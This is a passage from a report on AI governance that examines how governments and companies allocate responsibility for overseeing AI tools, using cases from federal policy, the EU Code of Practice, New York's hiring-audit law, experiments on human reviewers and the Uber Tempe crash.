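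OPM wanted to help agencies it considered too cautious, and it does not claim that having a reviewer is enough. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly influence who gets a job. M-25-21 states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems are similar on this point.

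Another problem with OPM's reasoning is that an agency classifies a tool before it knows how much time its staff will have to review the output. If a personnel officer has one seven-hour day to consider AI summaries of 300 applicants, she has 84 seconds for each. That is too little time to review the data independently, so the tool is probably high-impact by OPM's own test. But if the agency has already assumed that her review will be independent, it no longer has to do the testing, training and monitoring that would reveal whether it was.

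The assumption is especially doubtful where agencies have lost staff. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. The Federation of American Scientists warns more generally that agencies must now build much of their own governance. Agencies with little money may protect people less well, including those whose tools mostly affect people on low incomes.

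### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The companies that make the most capable models have to divide responsibility too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties for such models. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

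Commitment 8 concerns systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines four responsibilities. It presumes that a large company has allocated them properly if it follows the right-hand column, as appropriate for the risks:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
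|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, who delegate parts to their managers |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check their work, including by assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
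| Assurance | Tell the board or an independent body whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors as appropriate |

Smaller companies can give oversight to a single board member, and their boards can review the risk processes themselves from time to time.

The Code makes the head of product an owner of the risk, even though that person usually wants to release the model. This is sensible, because the people who build a product know most about it and can change it. The Code also requires a second executive who is not responsible for releasing a product. If the head of product wants to launch on Monday and the chief risk officer wants two more weeks of testing, Commitment 8 does not let the risk officer veto the launch. Another part of the Code forbids a company to proceed unless it has found the risks acceptable, so the outcome depends largely on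 whom the company has authorised to make that finding.

The Code's roles resemble the "three lines of defence" that many companies use to manage risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests how an AI developer could apply that scheme. The research team would report to the chief executive, while the risk team and the internal auditors would each report to the board or one of its committees. If the risk officer reports only to the chief executive, the chief executive can overrule the officer without the board finding out.

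Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. Testing a large model takes computing power because the model has to be run many times. If the product team controls the chips, the risk officer needs that team's cooperation to test the team's own product. The measure sets no amounts and requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation.

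Measure 8.3 asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture and gives examples of how to recognise one. In such a company, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys find that people are comfortable raising concerns. The company does not retaliate against anyone who takes well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities. Staff also use the internal reporting channels, which is a good indicator to include because a lack of reports could mean either that nothing is wrong or that people are afraid to report.

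In October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released a legal study of the commitment, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study interprets the text in light of its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and sets priorities for companies. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for allocating them. It applies the principle of *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. That principle could make the resources measure more demanding than it looks, because a company that names a chief risk officer but keeps the test results from her has not allocated the responsibility in practice.

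A chart of responsibilities also shows little about what the people on it decided. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that safety claims depend on choices, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She argues that companies do not have to disclose these as choices, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk work and show them to the AI Office on request, but the public does not see those records.

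### Roles at OpenAI and the missing auditor

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety work matches the Code. Under the April 2025 version of the company's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

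Three of the Code's responsibilities have a rough counterpart here. The board committee has oversight, the chief executive has ownership, and the advisory group supports and monitors. But the company's leadership appoints the advisory group, so if the group is overruled on a launch, the board committee is the main remaining check.

Assurance is harder to find, both at OpenAI and at other developers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers hire outside specialists to test particular capabilities and safeguards. They found little evidence that anyone checks other areas, such as the company's governance or whether it follows its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes an internal audit function and a designated owner for each major risk among its criteria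 for judging these frameworks.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of internal audit. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems cover matters such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of the model's files. Governance audits, which cover who may approve or halt a release, cost the least and stay valid longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audited once a year would release about three between audits.

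Auditors also need access to a model's code and test results, and every additional person with that access is a security risk. One compromise is for a chief audit executive inside the company to bring in outside specialists and control how much each one sees. This executive is less independent than an outside firm but can see more.

Three US states have begun to turn these internal frameworks into legal obligations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from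 2028 it will require an annual independent audit. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to do so. Outsiders need such audits to find out whether a company has followed its published framework.

### What people inside companies report

Companies that use AI seem to have trouble deciding who is responsible for what. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation and communicated poorly. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on faith. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering or reducing its risks.

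The researchers found the participants through their own professional contacts, and none was a machine-learning engineer, so the counts do not show how common these problems are. They do suggest how a duty can get lost when each department relies on a check that no one has made. In the benefits office, the lawyers might assume that IT tested the tool, IT might assume that purchasing obtained the supplier's test results, and purchasing might assume that the lawyers would have objected if anything was missing.

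Three of the 15 participants mentioned AI councils or steering committees, which can at least bring those departments together. Three participants, including one who had mentioned such a body, saw the supplier or product developer as accountable for the system. An organisation that takes this view has little reason to name an internal owner.

Parts of an organisation can also interpret the same policy differently. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. Five of the nine researchers work for LVMH, the luxury group. Head office had issued a charter of principles such as fairness and explainability, but each unit had to work out how to comply, and head office was still developing a way to check compliance during the study. The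 researchers found that units interpreted the guidance differently and that accountability for risk was inconsistent. The study covered only AI developed in-house, so it did not test how units handled products whose inner workings they could not see.

### Central boards and local owners

These cases raise the question of how much an organisation should decide centrally. A central board can compare systems, notice that two departments have the same problem and resist a manager who is eager to launch. But it knows little about each use. If an agency has 90 high-impact uses, as Veterans Affairs does, and its board meets for two hours a month, the board can spend 16 minutes a year on each. It would have to rely on what the owners wrote, and would probably miss details such as how common double shifts are among the city's cleaners.

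The local owner of an AI system knows how it performs day to day, or can ask a caseworker. But the local owner has usually promised that the system will save money. If a benefits director chose the tool, for example, admitting that it misreads hundreds of claims would reflect badly on that choice. M-25-21 tries to use both local and central officials. It tells agencies to let trained officials accept risks at "the lowest appropriate level" but reserves waivers for the chief AI officer. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a similar division for companies, in which a central team advises and local units decide how to apply shared minimum standards.

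Dividing authority by type of decision seems better than giving it all to local staff or to a central body. Local staff should be able to stop a system, because they see trouble first and an unnecessary pause is often easy to undo. The central body should choose the risk tier, grant exceptions and approve a restart, since the local owner has an interest in all three. This would also remove the weakness in the federal scheme, which requires less senior approval to determine that a use is not high-impact than to grant a waiver.

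Stopping a tool can also be risky. A hospital that switches off its sepsis alerts needs another way to find patients with sepsis that same night, so its policy has to describe what staff will do instead. In the benefits office, caseworkers would go back to deciding claims without the tool, which takes longer. If the daily target stayed the same, a caseworker who paused the tool would make every colleague miss it, so the policy would have to suspend the target while the tool is paused.

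## How compliance routines come to define adequate oversight

A new caseworker also learns from the daily target what the office means by a review. Suppose her half-day of training covers where to click and how to fill in the justification box. On the approval form, she confirms that she has "reviewed the recommendation", but she doesn't have to say what she looked at. The team manager's dashboard shows the number of reviews completed, and the director relies on it to sign a quarterly statement that a person reviews all refusals. Nobody has told the caseworker that a click is enough to count as a review, but nothing she has seen at work suggests otherwise.

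The office wants caseworkers to catch wrong refusals, but it counts completed reviews because the software records them automatically. To count missed errors, someone would have to decide the claims again. Suppose six of the day's 120 recommended refusals are wrong. At seven minutes each, the two caseworkers review all 120 and catch one error. At twenty minutes each, they review only 42, which contain about two errors, and catch both. The slower pace makes 78 claimants a day wait longer, and the dashboard shows 35 per cent of reviews completed instead of 100. A manager who sees only the dashboard will tell the caseworkers to speed up without knowing that they will catch fewer errors.

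### Decoupling, audit ritual and legal endogeneity

Sociologists can explain this without assuming that anyone is lazy or dishonest. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their offices and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. They called these expectations "myths" because people take them for granted whether or not the procedures work. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, which helps it attract money and survive.

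The expected procedure often fits the actual work badly, and close inspection would expose this. Organisations therefore separate their formal structure from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers inspect lightly, and data about results disappear from view. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan insisted that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff often make things work informally. For example, a caseworker may phone a cleaning company to ask about someone's usual hours, although the dashboard does not record such calls.

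In this theory, decoupling is most likely where outsiders find results hard to judge. It is easier for a customer to inspect a car than to tell whether a school has educated someone. AI oversight is also hard to judge, because its best result is a mistake that never reaches anyone. The theory therefore predicts that organisations will have similar oversight policies but very different practices, and will show little interest in measuring what their reviewers catch.

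The accounting scholar Michael Power thinks the paperwork also changes the work. His 1997 book *The Audit Society* described how auditing spread through British public life and how organisations reshape themselves so that auditors can check them. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he traces this to the audit trail, the chain of records behind a reported figure. People who produce these records daily come to treat the figure as a fact about performance, even if they know how much it leaves out. Caseworkers might complain about the number of "reviews completed" and still use it to judge which colleagues are good at the job.

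Power's theory predicts that measurement will keep expanding despite such complaints, but he doesn't think this is always bad. An aim that nobody records is easy to neglect. If the office counted how many claims with irregular earnings a specialist had rechecked, staff would have a reason to take those claims seriously.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how compliance routines came to influence the courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. As these became common, lawyers and eventually judges began to treat their existence as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because part of the law's meaning comes from the organisations it regulates.

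Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the presence of compliance structures alone. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures without examining them. The finding does not show how many of those employers would otherwise have lost, since a judge who already finds the employer's case convincing may also be more willing to trust its procedures.

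For AI oversight, the theory predicts that a tribunal will accept a signed policy and a log of approvals as proof of review. An appeal by the cleaner would have both features that made judges defer, because she has little clout and nobody can observe whether the caseworker really considered her claim.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 created a compliance routine when it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

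The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. US regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.7 and continuing to use the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how they get access to the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Gerchick et al. (2025), who analysed 44 published reports, write that even some auditors who have done this work say it isn't a holistic evaluation. For example, the required audit does not cover age, which is the subject of the largest group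 of claims against Workday.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could use the same product, and only one would need an audit because it gives the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the tool meets the test. Having a recruiter glance at every score helps the employer argue that the law doesn't apply, much as a reviewer can take a federal hiring tool out of the "high-impact" category under OPM's reasoning.

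Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits and notices in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer:

| Employers | Checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

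The evidence does not show that about 95 per cent of these employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also be withholding an audit, have sent its notices by email or post, or have put the documents where the students couldn't find them. Some of these explanations involve a breach and others don't. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies and so can count only the employers that visibly comply.

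Twenty-six employers replied to the team, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. The sample was largely employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry said in interviews for a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Withholding such a report may make financial sense, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit that uses the employer's own figures as evidence could cost more.

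### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results, published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential instances. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

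According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits. Its review could therefore find faults in an audit but could not identify employers that had published nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. This is weak reassurance because most of the test complaints were misdirected.

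The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It is unclear whether the law would have let it look for them, since Wright and colleagues write that the department has no proactive investigatory powers, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the audit's "significant enforcement gaps" in an August briefing for employers.

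A separate state audit of the city's own AI governance noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. In reply, a city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the latest annual report "featured a record number of algorithmic tools documented". As with the UK register, a longer list does not show how many tools are missing or whether anyone is supervising the tools on it.

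### How the theories fare

Meyer and Rowan's theory fits the city's enforcement well. The department inspected lightly, left its workbook unused and chose not to look for further problems. Meyer and Rowan also observed that governments tend to evaluate programmes they only partly control, and here a state office was auditing a city department. They listed promises of reform among the ways organisations cope with the gap between structure and practice, so the department's acceptance of ten recommendations is not yet evidence of change.

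The theory that organisations adopt ceremonial procedures to gain legitimacy explains employers' behaviour less well, since it would lead us to expect more than the 18 audits the students found. Employers probably published so few because a bias audit produces a number that a plaintiff can use. Some seem to have preferred a different ceremonial procedure, a policy stating that "a human makes every hiring decision", which carries less of that risk and may also take the tool outside the law.

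The department appears to have inferred compliance largely from the existence of a report, which partly supports Edelman's theory. No one yet knows whether courts will do the same, and employers who hide their audits evidently don't expect them to help in court. In the older discrimination cases, the structures that protected employers were mostly offices and procedures, which reveal little about outcomes.

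Power's account helps explain what the audits contain. They cover what an auditor can calculate from available data, and the rules let employers leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of that data. Employers used this rule to omit a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The rule is sensible because ratios for tiny groups are unreliable, but as a result the audits provide the least information about some of the people with the most reason to worry.

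### The case for internal discretion

Other research has found that companies can give substance to vague duties. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, interviewed American chief privacy officers whose peers had named them as leaders in the field. They largely agreed with critics that US privacy law was weak and incomplete as written. But they found a growing emphasis on preventing uses of data that would violate customers' expectations, in addition to the usual notices and consent forms. They credit this to the rise of privacy professionals, the emergence of the Federal Trade Commission as a privacy regulator, and pressure from advocates, markets and the media. They warn that expanding consent procedures at the expense of these developments would do harm.

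Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leaders, so they could learn what a good privacy officer can achieve, but not how many companies have one. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2017) objects that such officers may set policy at the top but cannot by themselves build privacy into a company's daily routine. A city's chief AI officer could have the same difficulty if she writes an excellent policy but never watches a caseworker use an AI tool.

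Research on regulation also gives reasons for leaving organisations some discretion. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), in *Management-Based Regulation*, used that term for rules that require firms to build a public goal into their management but let them decide how. A fish processor, for instance, must identify where contamination could occur and monitor those points under a plan it writes itself. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), their later article, draws on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and concludes that the approach can work well when firms differ greatly and regulators find results hard to monitor. Both conditions apply to AI oversight. Article 26(3) of the AI Act similarly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

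However, Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling would occur under the same condition, when results are hard to monitor. The two theories predict different outcomes in much the same circumstances, and which outcome occurs seems to depend on what outsiders do. Coglianese and Lazer say that regulators have to intervene at several stages, which is demanding because people disagree about what good management is. New York's department, by contrast, mostly waited for complaints.

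Taken together, these studies suggest when each view is more likely to be right:

| | Routines tend to replace the aim if | Discretion tends to give a duty substance if |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Nobody measures the errors that get through | Someone outside the team regularly rechecks a sample |
| Scope | An organisation can exempt itself without explanation | It must give reasons that an outsider can challenge |
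| Inspection | The regulator checks that a document exists | The regulator examines the work at several stages |
| Internal specialists | They write policy but cannot delay a launch | They have authority, and outside pressure supports them |
| Bad news | Publishing a poor result is riskier than staying silent | Staying silent is at least as risky |

Evidence from employment supports the emphasis on results. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which tangible goals, such as agreements with hiring targets and timetables, increased the numbers of women and minority managers when employers were held accountable for meeting them. Diversity training and networking programmes did little, and some may have done harm. The benefits office has no comparable goal for reducing wrong refusals. If the city published the share of refusals that a specialist later found to be wrong, the director would have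 a reason to ask whether seven minutes is enough.

### Signs of working oversight

An outsider who wants to know whether oversight works can look for times when it changed something, especially when the change was inconvenient. Recorded overrides are the most direct sign, but their number means little without an estimate of how many errors the tool makes. Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 refusals and caseworkers override ten, all correctly. A specialist then rechecks 200 of the 990 refusals they approved and finds eight wrong, which suggests about 40 wrong refusals in total. The caseworkers have caught ten of roughly 50 errors. If the specialist had found no errors, the same ten overrides would be an excellent result.

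Suspending a system is stronger evidence of oversight, because it usually means losing money or time. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The prospect of an audit may have made its managers reconsider whether they needed the tools there, or they may just have wanted to avoid publishing the results. Either way, applicants in other cities got no benefit. A useful record of a suspension would therefore include who stopped the system, what they had noticed and what changed before it restarted. If an organisation has never suspended a system, its systems might be reliable, or its staff might not know how to stop them.

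Organisations rarely announce the purchases they refused, but an auditor can ask a review board for its rejections and the conditions it attached to approvals. A board that has approved all 60 proposals it received may have deterred managers from submitting bad ones, so the auditor should also ask about proposals that managers withdrew or rewrote.

Revised policies are evidence of oversight if the organisation can connect the changes to something it learned. If the caseworkers' guide gains a warning about irregular earnings a week after the cleaner's appeal, somebody has read the appeal and acted on it. A policy is much weaker evidence if only its date changes each January.

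Any of these signs can become another routine. If the director starts requiring ten overrides a month, caseworkers will supply ten, probably on the claims where an override is easiest to justify. An auditor would learn more by picking five overrides at random and asking the caseworkers what they noticed in each.

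## Whether the people held responsible can intervene

Those five conversations would show what caseworkers notice when they look closely at a claim, but other people's decisions determine how many claims they have time to examine that way. Suppose the city extends the tool to all its benefits. The tool now makes 1,200 recommendations a day, of which 60 (5 per cent) are wrong. The director assigns four reviewers for six hours a day each. Many of the new claims are simple, so a full review takes eight minutes on average instead of the twenty that housing claims needed. These figures are invented, but an office could measure or estimate all of them.

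### Seventy-two seconds per claim

The four reviewers have 1,440 minutes a day between them. If they look at every recommendation, they can spend 72 seconds on each, enough to read the tool's summary and perhaps open one payslip. If they catch 20 per cent of the errors at that speed, they will find 12 a day and the other 48 will take effect.

Alternatively, they could give fewer claims a full review. They can complete 180 in 1,440 minutes, and if they pick these at random, the 180 will contain about nine errors. They would catch 80 per cent of those, or 7.2 on an average day. Full review therefore catches fewer errors than skimming, because it leaves 1,020 claims unread.

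The ranking would reverse if skimming caught less than 12 per cent of errors, and it could easily catch so few. In the experiment Anthropic commissioned on approval prompts, testers refused only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each claim reaches her fiftieth after an hour. If her team caught 5 per cent of errors, it would find three a day. Approving commands is a different task, so the figure may not apply to reviewing claims. But an office that has never measured how many errors its own reviewers catch can't tell which method protects more claimants.

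| What the office does | Claims reviewed | Errors found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Skims everything | 1,200 | 12 |
| Gives full reviews to a random selection | 180 | 7.2 |
| Does the same with eight reviewers | 360 | 14.4 |
| Does the same with four reviewers, but halves the review time with better documents | 360 | 14.4 |
| Gives full reviews to the 180 claims most likely to be wrong | 180 | 24 |

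The last row assumes that the first 180 claims in the queue contain half of the day's errors. The reviewers catch 24 of these 30 errors. To build such a queue, somebody has to know where the tool tends to fail, for instance on irregular earnings. The office can then catch more errors than it would by hiring four more people, and at far lower cost. Even so, 36 wrong recommendations a day get through. Fully reviewing all 1,200 claims would take 160 hours a day, or nearly 27 reviewers. If the supplier cut the tool's error rate from 5 to 3 per cent, it would prevent 24 errors a day.

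The reviewers control little except how hard they concentrate. Internal policy set their number and hours. Procurement set the volume, because the city bought a tool that makes a recommendation on every claim, and the choice of product fixed most of the error rate. The default risk score also affects the error rate. The eight minutes depend on the documentation and the screen, since a reviewer who has to search for the payslips needs longer. Documentation and the training that internal policy provides also influence how many errors she catches in the time she has. The order of the queue is a default setting, and the contract determines whether the office may change it.

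The example leaves out wrongful overrides. If skimming reviewers overturn 2 per cent of the 1,140 correct recommendations, they introduce about 23 new errors while removing 12. At the same rate, a full review of the 180 claims in the better queue would introduce three. The errors also do different harm. If a reviewer wrongly overturns a refusal, the city pays someone who does not qualify, whereas a wrong refusal can leave a cleaner unable to pay her rent.

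The example also leaves out fatigue and appeals, which correct some errors later. It assumes the office may leave claims unread. If the instructions for use require a review of every refusal, an office with four reviewers would have to skim to comply even on paper. With the targeted queue, errors outside the known problem areas may never reach a reviewer. Reserving 20 of the 180 daily places for random claims would give the office 400 random reviews in a month of 20 working days, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate across all claims.

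### Experiments on overseers

The arithmetic takes the detection rates as given. Experiments suggest that reviewers with enough time and full authority may still accept bad recommendations.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do two tasks. To simulate work, participants added up numbers for five minutes, and to simulate repaying a loan, they played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent, while the "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

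The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in the same two countries. Each chose between two applicants twelve times and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive recommendations from a fair model and 477 to receive recommendations from a generic one. They told the generic-model group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

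The warning did not make the professionals reject the generic model's advice more often than the fair model's. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic model also led professionals to discriminate against Italians.

The professionals often went against the software's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The paper calls this algorithm aversion, the opposite of the automation bias that the AI Act warns about. A recommendation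 can therefore influence each choice only weakly and still change which group loses out overall. An auditor who saw how often these professionals departed from the advice might well have concluded that their oversight was working.

Professionals who had said they preferred men, or applicants of a certain nationality, tended to favor those applicants to the same degree with either model or with none. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. An office that corrects its tool may therefore still get unfair results from its reviewers.

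In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and said that without feedback on past decisions they could not judge whether they or the AI had been right. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, helps explain the results by dividing monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The professionals had the information, because they had been warned about the model and could see how it weighted gender, but they had no agreed standard for how to use it.

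The experiment was artificial in important ways. The stakes were a few euros, nobody lost a real job, and the task was mental arithmetic. The professionals also saw only the characteristics the researchers had selected for the models, so they had little basis for recognizing when a prediction was wrong.

Overseers may do better when they have information the tool lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff on a child-welfare hotline in the United States who used a tool that scored each family's risk. A technical fault had made the tool display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the case, including what the caller had reported. The caseworker who knows how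 cleaning shifts work is in a similar position, if she has time to use what she knows.

Awareness of past failures may also help. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, they followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a group. The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias, though it is unclear how long that alertness lasted.

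These results don't support a single detection rate that an office could use. Detection seems to depend on time, independent information, feedback and repetition, and a half-hour experiment can show little about how well people detect errors after hundreds of days on the job.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In a well-documented failure of human oversight, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

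The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards the centre console |
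| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left at 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

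The engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the system would only slow the car gradually, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

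Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the car's own emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

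Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to a single operator with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. The change also removed a safeguard, because the second person might have seen a hazard or reminded a colleague to put down a phone.

Every car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job and had no background in safety management.

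Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

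The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to guard against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal blame.

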